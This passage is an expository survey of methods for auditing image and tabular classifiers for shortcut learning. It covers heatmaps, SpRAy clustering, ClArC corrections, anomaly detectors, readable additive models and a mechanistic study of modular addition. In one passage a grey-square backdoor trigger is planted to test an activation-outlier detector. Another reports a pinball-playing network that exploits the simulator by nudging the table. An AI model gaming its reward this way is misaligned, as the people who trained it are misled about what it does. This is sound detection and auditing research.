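User studies do not always test whether explanations help people find a fault they did not already suspect. The instructions for one study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tell participants that the models suffer from shortcut learning, give the example of a wolf detector that relies on snow, and then ask them to mark the irrelevant concepts. Uninformative explanations can also leave people less able to predict a classifier's decisions than if they had seen no explanation, as they did in experiments that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025)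 describes.

### Why heatmaps highlight harmless watermarks

More recently, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined the false alarms directly in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

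If heatmaps reflect what a model has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for the first group than for the others. All five tested methods highlighted it for every group, including networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how brightly the heatmaps marked that area, while its link to dogs in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

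The heatmaps can be partly defended, because a watermark can affect a network's output even if the network never learned to associate watermarks with dogs. It might cover a dog's ear, for example. Networks trained without watermarks did score somewhat lower on watermarked images. But an auditor wants to know whether the network treats the watermark as evidence of a dog or the watermark merely interferes with recognition, and these heatmaps could hardly distinguish the two.

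Clark and colleagues used the same settings as the study that first reported the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright watermark, and they argue that researchers should re-examine such successes. The heatmaps in the COVID-19 audit might likewise have highlighted the laterality markers whether or not the models relied on them, though this objection does not apply to the marker swaps.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

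Other researchers have tested heatmaps on ordinary medical classifiers by checking whether the bright area covers the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own to show how well radiologists agree. The best method was Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's late layers. Its overlap with the reference was on average about a quarter worse than the second group's, and the gap was largest for small or complicated shapes and for findings that appeared in several places. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the outline only 36% of the time.

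Arun and colleagues compared eight methods with a much cruder one, which averaged all the outlines in their training and validation data into a single map and used it for every patient. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, this fixed map scored 0.142 on a measure of localization that runs from 0 to 1. Only one method, XRAI, did significantly better, with 0.224, and a network trained specifically to outline the disease scored 0.404. For pneumonia, too, only XRAI beat the fixed map. But XRAI failed another test because its heatmaps changed too little when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. This suggests that the heatmaps depend heavily on the image and too little on the model.

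Results vary with the task. The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained that the heatmaps of a muscle-disease model were "very broad and generic", and five fully distrusted the model. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the heatmap's brightest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases across 912 lung scans. In that study, radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps, but they had already read the same scans once without them.

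All these comparisons assume that the classifier uses the same parts of the image as a radiologist would. If it relies on a shortcut instead, an accurate heatmap will miss the disease and score poorly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method was at fault. Their results are a good reason not to use heatmaps for locating disease, but weaker evidence about whether heatmaps can expose shortcuts. The results with the fixed map and the randomized weights are more relevant to auditing, because a map can't explain a diagnosis unless it depends on both the patient and the model.

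### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the trouble is mathematical. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the features add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if it treats each feature on its own whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of the features. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

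Suppose an auditor uses such a method to decide whether a model responds to small changes in one feature. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. In the worst case over the possible models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the theorem guarantees the auditor nothing better than guessing.

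Integrated gradients can correctly describe how a pixel's difference from a black baseline affects a model's score, yet be useless as a guide to what happens near the actual image. In a toy case, one watermark pixel has brightness 1 and the black baseline is 0. Model A's score rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Model B's score falls from 0 to −1 over the same range, then rises back to 0 at brightness 1 and keeps rising. Integrated gradients gives the pixel a contribution of 1 in model A, where a small change from brightness 1 has no effect, and 0 in model B, where the same change has a large effect.

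The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes, and that the possible models include ones whose outputs can vary freely between that range and the baseline, as neural networks' outputs can. It assumes nothing about training, so the networks people actually train may or may not behave this way. It is also less informative about large changes, such as deleting a watermark. In the toy case, the contribution equals the effect of turning the pixel black, but the two no longer match when features interact. For example, if the score is lung × marker and both equal 1, integrated gradients gives each a contribution of 0.5, although removing the marker lowers the score from 1 to 0.

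Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test, and on images the simpler methods did no better. But each "feature" in the image tests was a single pixel, while an auditor reading a heatmap usually judges a whole region.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which provably detects a response to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the paper recommends querying the model repeatedly. Its example tests whether changing a pixel's brightness by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output can't change faster than its input. By the paper's formula, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting such a response to a single pixel. Testing ten pixels together takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially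 with the number of pixels. An auditor can run that many on an X-ray classifier, but still has to choose which ten pixels to test.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) later proved that when features are correlated, as shortcuts often are, no ranking of them can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature in order all at once. Rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. For two interchangeable features, retraining with a new random seed reverses the order half the time. A ranking can still be faithful to one finished model, so the theorem matters less for auditing that model than for extending the result to the next version. After retraining, a model that relied on the marker may rely on the image border instead.

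### Experts and searches over many cases

Specialists who look through thousands of cases might find faults that Adebayo's survey participants would miss. The dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit, for example, noticed the darker surrounding skin unprompted. However, they were examining generated images, not heatmaps, and since nobody had planted the problem, there is no way to count what they missed.

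There is better evidence that relying on a few cases is a mistake. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studied a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a contribution of 0.48. More strongly positive words contributed at least that much only 3.1% of the time, so generalizing from that review would have been misleading. Conclusions drawn from 10 or even 30 reviews were often unreliable too.

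In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) came closer to testing the reply itself. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which, for instance, laughter always accompanied applause. Their method silences short stretches of a clip to find which ones affect the prediction, and keeps the tenth that affects it most. Six audio models describe what remains, and a language model looks for themes that recur across 30 clips of a class but not in other classes. The researchers don't tell any of these models what the fault is.

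Four of the five classifiers learned their planted shortcut. The method identified three of these shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking", but described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". The fifth classifier was trained on the sound of clocks alongside dogs but did not learn to rely on the clocks, and the method correctly did not report them. This was the experiment's fairest check for false alarms, but it was only one case. The method also reported "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without the planted laughter. A human auditor would have had to investigate and dismiss that report.

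Another approach looks for a shift in the kind of evidence a model uses. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that take both an image and text, and measured how much the image and the text each contributed to the prediction. In medical cases, a hospital token planted in the image changed the dominant source from text to image. The method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms, though each group contained at most 15 inputs. An auditor could notice such a shift without knowing what the fault looked like, if they knew the usual balance between image and text.

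This kind of search may miss rare faults. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that methods that summarize a whole dataset often miss shortcuts a model uses only occasionally. In the audio experiment, every training clip of the affected class contained the planted sound, so a theme was bound to recur if the classifier relied on that sound. A hospital tag on one X-ray in fifty would be much harder to find in a sample of 30.

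## Searching a whole dataset for wrong reasons: skin lesions, factory parts and satellite images

A person who reads heatmaps one at a time may get through a few dozen and miss a fault that affects one image in fifty. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in which a computer makes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. The person doesn't need to suspect a particular fault beforehand, but has to recognize one when a group of heatmaps highlights it.

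Their main example was the horse classifier that relied on a copyright watermark. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the statistics of many small image patches and passes the summary to a simple classifier. They compared it with a deep neural network trained first on a much larger photograph collection and then on the same PASCAL VOC images. Both models recognized horses very accurately.

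### Passing the score back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's score. Each unit in the network receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and this share is then divided among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i in the earlier layer to unit j, usually unit i's activation times the connection weight. The sum over k covers all the units that feed unit j. The calculation repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score.

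Suppose a small network gives a photograph a horse score of 10. A unit that responds to animal shapes contributed 4 points, and a unit that responds to lettering contributed 6. The horse's body and a fence contributed equally to the shape unit, so each gets 2 of its 4 points. Text in the corner of the photograph contributed three times as much to the lettering unit as the fence did, so the text gets 4.5 of its 6 points and the fence gets 1.5. The totals are 4.5 for the text, 3.5 for the fence and 2 for the horse.

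Relevance propagation divides up the score, not its rate of change, so a unit whose output has reached its maximum can still receive relevance even though its gradient is zero. But the auditor has to choose a rule for the division, and that choice affects the heatmap, much as the choice of baseline affects integrated gradients. One rule counts only positive contributions, and another splits the relevance equally among the inputs regardless of what they contributed. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for different models and layers.

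### Sorting the heatmaps

SpRAy then processes the heatmaps in four steps:

1. Shrink them all to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes the statistics more manageable.
2. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, forming a graph.
3. Find groups with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest.
4. Show a person the images and heatmaps in the groups that stand out.

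Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the mathematics of the middle steps. A common measure of the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 as they diverge, and σ controls how quickly it falls. S is the table of all these similarities, and D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The algorithm computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix, and finds the eigenvalues of L.

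In a toy case, four heatmaps highlight the horse and two highlight the corner. If the similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups, so the jump after the second eigenvalue means there are two groups. Real heatmaps never separate this cleanly, so the auditor looks for an unusually large jump, called an eigengap. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues also give each heatmap a short list of coordinates. Similar heatmaps get similar coordinates, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate the groups.

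Clustering the photographs directly would be simpler, but it might group them by the colour of the grass even if the classifier didn't use that colour.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

In the horse class, SpRAy found four strategies. The Fisher vector classifier recognized some images by the horse and rider, and others by hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two groups it relied on the watermark, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. These groups were presumably separate because the watermark landed in a different place once the heatmaps were made the same shape, which suggests that the grouping depends heavily on position.

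About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier could no longer recognize the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. Removing the tag left the neural network's score almost unchanged, so the network served as a rough control. These edits also largely answer the objection that heatmaps highlight watermarks whether or not a model relies on them.

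However, the horse tag is weak evidence for the search itself, since Lapuschkin and colleagues had already seen the tag in individual heatmaps. A better example is a fault they found in the neural network, which accepted only square images. The software padded the edges of the others, and in aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed the fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy led them to it by showing unusually large eigengaps for the aeroplane class. Changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output.

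This fault came from the preparation of the images, so an auditor who examined only the original photographs would not have found it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied relevance propagation to networks that play video games, where it is less obvious what a wrong reason would be. In a pinball game, the heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. The network was scoring by nudging the table, which kept the ball passing over a switch without triggering the tilt penalty. On a real machine a few strong nudges would end the turn, but the simulated game allowed them, and the network was trained only to score highly. The heatmaps revealed the strategy, but the researchers had to decide whether it counted as cheating.

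### From twenty classes to a thousand

Looking for eigengaps by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a separability score for each class. The score is high when the groups of heatmaps are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. An auditor can then start with the highest-scoring classes.

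This search found many odd clusters. Some images of garbage trucks had the same watermark, and some images of cardboard cartons had Chinese characters printed across them. Some stoles were on mannequins, and the heatmaps highlighted the mannequins' heads. The laptop class scored very high because it contained many nearly identical pictures of a laptop lid rendered from one angle.

To check the ranking, the researchers examined the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a good indicator of a suspicious feature, but a low score did not guarantee that a class had none. The most distinct cluster was not always the suspicious one. In the swimming trunks class, the two most distinct of 32 clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed men's bare upper bodies, indicated a shortcut.

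A cluster can also make a feature seem more important than it is. When Anders and colleagues pasted the garbage truck watermark onto all their test images, accuracy barely fell. Adding the cutting lines of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy collapse, but it is debatable whether those lines are a wrong reason, since they are what makes a picture of a panda a jigsaw puzzle.

The paper also tested the search on planted faults. The researchers made ten datasets of handwritten digits, coloured a fifth of the images of a different digit in each, and trained a network on each dataset. The separability score was high for six digits. Five of those networks clearly relied on the colour, while the sixth was comparatively little affected by it. For the digit 8 the score was close to zero, although the network tended to mistake other coloured digits for an 8. The search therefore caught most of the planted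 shortcuts but missed at least one, even in a very simple setting.

In another experiment, the researchers put a small grey square on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in one dataset. In a second dataset, they put it on a tenth of all the pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes. This creates a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model ignore everything else in the image. A known detection method that looks for outliers among the activations ranked the backdoor images perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but it did hardly better than chance on the aeroplanes with the square. In the backdoor images, the square is the only thing that fits the label, while a real aeroplane with a square on it still looks like an aeroplane. Auditors who test a method on planted backdoors may therefore learn little about how well it finds ordinary shortcuts.

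### Coloured patches beside moles

ISIC 2019 is a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Some show colourful sticking plasters next to the lesion, but only in the class of melanocytic nevi, which are harmless moles. A classifier that learns this association could classify a melanoma as harmless because there is a plaster beside it. Anders and colleagues describe the plasters as a known problem with the data, so this case tests whether a correction works, not whether the search can find an unknown fault.

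Their correction begins like the concept scores that Adebayo and colleagues tested, by finding a direction v in activation space, here the one that separates mole images with plasters from those without. It then replaces whatever an image has along that direction with the average for plaster-free images:

corrected a = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here a is the image's activations, z is the average activations of the plaster-free images, and v has length 1. Suppose there are two activations and v points along the second. If the image's activations are (0.8, 0.9) and the plaster-free average for the second is 0.1, the corrected activations are (0.8, 0.1). The rest of the network stays the same and needs no further training.

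To measure the effect, the researchers added the plaster direction to the activations of the training images, then applied the correction. The table shows the average probability that the classifier gave to each image's true class and to the harmless mole class. These averages can add up to more than 1 because many of the images are harmless moles.

| Where in the network | Class | Unaltered | Plaster direction added | Added, then corrected |
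|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | Harmless mole | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Layer 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Layer 4 | Harmless mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Layer 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Layer 10 | Harmless mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layers 4 and 10, adding the direction made the classifier call nearly everything a harmless mole, which suggests that the direction represents something specific to that class. The recovery in the last column is less impressive, because the correction deletes whatever lies along the direction the researchers had just added. The correction restored most of the original output even in the input rows, where the direction didn't represent the plasters, since adding it lowered the probability of a harmless mole to zero.

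The heatmaps of real photographs with plasters are better evidence that the correction removed the right thing. In the paper's three examples, correcting at layer 10 reduced the plaster's relevance and increased the mole's, while at layer 4 the mole sometimes lost relevance too. A more direct test would be to paste plasters beside melanomas and count how many the classifier labels harmless before and after the correction. The correction only removes a clue, so it can't teach the classifier anything new about melanoma.

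The same method worked less well on a model that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of a man. Collars and visible ears often appeared together in the training photographs, and the correction seemed to suppress both. The correction reversed a larger share of the model's errors than of its correct answers, but overall accuracy fell because the model had been right 94% of the time. The plaster was probably much easier to remove because it is a separate object that has nothing to do with the mole.

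### Anomaly detectors in factory inspection

Factories often can't collect enough examples of every possible defect to train an ordinary classifier. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal products look like and scores each new image by how unusual it is. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such detectors give defective products high scores because of the defect. It used MVTec, a benchmark of photographs of products and materials such as bottles, zippers and wood, in which people have marked the defective pixels.

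They didn't cluster the heatmaps. With the defects already marked, they could compare each heatmap with the right answer and calculate a score for every product:

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUROC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. With both expressed as percentages, a score near 100 means the detector finds the defective products but its heatmaps highlight something else. Three of the highest scores came from detectors with quite different designs.

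| Product | Type of detector | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score | What the heatmap highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Autoencoder | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 | Fine detail on the outer part of the bottle, while the contamination was in the centre |
| Wood | Kernel density estimator | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 | The grain, more than the small holes |
| Zipper | Deep one-class model | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 | The edge between the fabric and the white background, while the zipper was open |

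An autoencoder compresses an image, rebuilds it, and uses the difference between the two versions as its score. The contamination in the bottle was easier to rebuild than some normal detail around the edge, so the edge contributed more to the score. A kernel density estimator compares a new image with all the normal ones. Kauffmann and colleagues show that for images with many pixels this amounts to measuring the distance from the average normal image. Every board has its own grain, which differs from the average over a large area, so a few small holes add little to the score.

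Kauffmann and colleagues trace this problem to the structure of the detectors, so even vast amounts of training data would not fix it. It differs from a shortcut in the usual sense, where a model exploits a feature that predicted a label in the training data. An auditor who searched the training photographs for suspicious correlations would therefore find nothing wrong. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later examined the same question more generally for models trained without labels.

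The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. A heatmap that traced only the outline of a large stain would get a low explanation accuracy even though the detector had found the stain. As with the radiologists' outlines, a mismatch may also come from the heatmap method. The bottle is a more convincing case than you would think from its score alone, because the heatmap highlighted a completely different part of the bottle.

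The researchers found that combining several types of detector reduced the problem, because each type had different weaknesses. They used benchmark photographs, though, and an auditor on a production line would first need someone to mark the defects.

### A harder test in 2026

Delzer and Bender tested both the search and the corrections under much less favourable conditions. They used five image datasets, two of them medical, and trained networks that relied on a shortcut in each. Four of the datasets came in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the two-sided version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in both classes. In the one-sided version, it matched in 98% of one class and 50% of the other. Each of the rare groups that contradicted the shortcut had only ten images, eight for training and two for validation.

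The networks scored very well on ordinary measures. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides with and without breast cancer, the network trained on the two-sided version was 99% accurate on validation images. But it was only 55.3% accurate on a balanced test set, where the colour cast of the two hospitals' slides no longer predicted cancer.

The researchers then used SpRAy to identify which images contained the shortcut. They already knew which ones did, so they could score the result.

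| Dataset | Shortcut | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Brightness of the background | Nearly perfect in both versions |
| Smiling faces | How opaque a watermark is | Poor in the two-sided version, unusable in the one-sided version |
| Blond hair | Gender | Unusable in both versions |
| Camelyon17 | Colour cast of the hospital's slides | Unusable in the two-sided version, 65% to nearly 100% correct by group in the one-sided version |
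| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% correct by group |

In one group of 30 smiling-face images that the search had picked out as exceptions, only six really were. This poor result for the watermark is surprising, because the method's original showpiece was also a watermark, the tag on horse pictures. But the horse tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Every face image had a watermark, which varied only in opacity, and each class had just ten exceptions to find.

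Even the usable results took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced good groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the heatmaps' coordinates. They also had to try many settings, especially different network layers to take the relevance scores from. They doubt that someone who didn't already know what the shortcut was could have reproduced their results.

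In some of the failures, the search may have found something useful. For Camelyon17, it grouped slides by a black bar across part of the image, which appeared in only one class. For blond hair, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions from the shortcut they had planted, but an auditor might well want to know about both. Without correct labels for the bar or the background, nobody could measure how well the search had identified them.

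The study also compared five ways of correcting the networks. The table averages results over all nine versions of the datasets. Accuracy is the average over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. Every method that required labels for which images contained the shortcut used correct labels.

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
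| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images, which a teacher labels, to the training data | 84.1% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains the network with a penalty for responding to the shortcut's direction | 78.9% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction, as in the skin-lesion case | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on the groups that do worst | 71.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | 68.8% |
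| No correction | | 64.7% |

The top method is designed to have a human expert as its teacher, but in this study the teacher was a model trained on data without the shortcut, an advantage that an auditor may lack. Sidney Bender, one of the two researchers, was also first author on the paper that introduced the method. Deep feature reweighting, at the bottom of the ranking, works best with images that the network has never seen. Here it had to reuse the training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly.

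The ranking also doesn't show how much results differed between datasets. Counterfactual knowledge distillation left accuracy unchanged at 75.4% on the one-sided version of Camelyon17, and the researchers couldn't work out why. Of the top three methods, only P-ClArC improved every network.

Corrections were less reliable when they depended on SpRAy's labels. With the correct labels, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8%, but with SpRAy's labels it lowered accuracy to 68.8%. The very small validation sets also made corrections less reliable, since in most of the datasets a single image could change the measured accuracy of a rare group by 50 percentage points. Delzer and Bender sometimes chose a poor correction when a much better one was among the candidates.

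### What the search needs

Grouping heatmaps works best when the same clue appears in the same part of every image. The aeroplane padding was always at the border, and the laptop lid always at the same angle. Satellite images would be harder to search because analysts typically cut them into square tiles, and a road or a field can be anywhere in a tile. Two heatmaps that highlight the same misleading road may not overlap. A black strip where the satellite's coverage ended would probably be as easy to find as the padding. But a difference in colour between sensors or seasons would affect the whole tile, like the colour cast on the Camelyon17 slides, and the search might miss it.

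Taking relevance scores from inside the network can help, because the deeper layers respond to an object more or less regardless of its position. Anders and colleagues found the bare upper bodies using scores from an intermediate layer. But the best layer differs from one shortcut to the next, so an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut has no obvious way to choose.

The search also needs a fixed label, such as "horse" or "melanocytic nevus", so that every heatmap explains the same output. An anomaly score fits less well because it can be high for a different reason each time. A scratch may be anywhere on a product, so even a perfect detector's heatmaps might not form groups, and an odd group would be harder to notice.

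Finally, someone has to recognize that a group is odd. Anyone can see that a watermark isn't part of a horse, but it takes a specialist to know that a follicle's stage of growth depends on its layers of cells and not on its size, even though the larger follicles in the dataset are usually more mature. Delzer and Bender found nothing wrong with the altered Camelyon17 slides that had failed to correct the network, but they acknowledge that judging such images takes expert knowledge of tissue.

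## Models small enough to read in full

Heatmaps are limited by the inputs an auditor has. Some models are simple enough to read directly, so an auditor can see how they would treat a patient who isn't in the data.

### A pneumonia model with 56 terms

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another method produced written rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

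The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death matched the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its neural networks. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma variable. But they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead, a less accurate model with one readable weight per variable.

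Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate model that people can still read. It is an additive model, which means that it adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one variable, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ gives the joint contribution of two variables. The pneumonia model has 46 single-variable terms and 10 pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. Its baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient had both and the other terms added nothing, the total would be −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30%.

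Asthma is either present or absent, so its curve has only two points, and the point for asthmatics was below zero. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting it doesn't shift the average prediction, because every term averages zero over the training patients. Caruana and colleagues describe both repairs but report no results for a repaired model. An expert also can't use the data to decide how high the redrawn point should be, since so few asthmatics went without intensive care. Wheezing, another of the 46 variables, might still carry some of the same misleading signal after the asthma term is deleted.

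The asthma term is weak evidence that reading a model exposes unknown faults, because the researchers already knew about it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are better evidence, because the 1990s project had not noticed that they also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like the asthma patients, got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate also had an odd shape, which led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently coded every normal heart rate as zero.

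The model was also at least as accurate as less readable ones. The table gives the AUROC on two tasks. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
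| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees trained in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readmission model was as accurate as its best competitor, but it had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than going through every term. One of the patients had already been an inpatient 40 times. The terms' contributions are exact, unlike those in most heatmaps, but reading the explanations for a few patients has the same weakness as reading a few heatmaps.

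### The case for using only readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a general argument for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation completely faithful to a model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the people relying on it may not know which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consists of meaningful variables.

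The pneumonia results support her on accuracy. But they depend on each variable having a meaning of its own, as asthma and age do. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless to a radiologist, and a model that added up a contribution from each word would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score.

Nobody has built a model that is readable by design and can also do open-ended language work, so Rudin's advice is little help to an auditor examining a frontier model. It is still good advice for someone deciding whether to use one, since a hospital that needs only a pneumonia risk score doesn't need a chatbot.

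### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers have also read a neural network that nobody designed to be readable. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17, as on a clock with 113 hours.

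The network had one layer, with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right. By studying its weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle's sine and cosine.
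2. Add the two angles with trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the scores at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and choose the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. In our example, at k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and the correct answer 17 scores 1. The other frequencies separate the two. If all five counted equally, 25 would total about 1.4 and 17 would total 5.

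Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its outputs made it perform worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas without affecting accuracy. The description is far more complete than a heatmap, but still slightly incomplete, because the other 79 neurons fit such formulas less well.

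It helped that the network had few neurons and did only one thing. It also had few possible inputs, so the researchers could run it on every pair, and they knew the right answer to each. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work and relied on the mathematics of this particular task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms, which revealed the frequencies, as elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact analysis would be hard for other kinds of modular arithmetic, since not every operation has an analytical algorithm to look for. A small network with a narrow task may therefore still be hard to describe completely.

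The network also did not add the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people might use simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. An auditor who looked only for carrying would not have found that method.

### Circuits in larger language models

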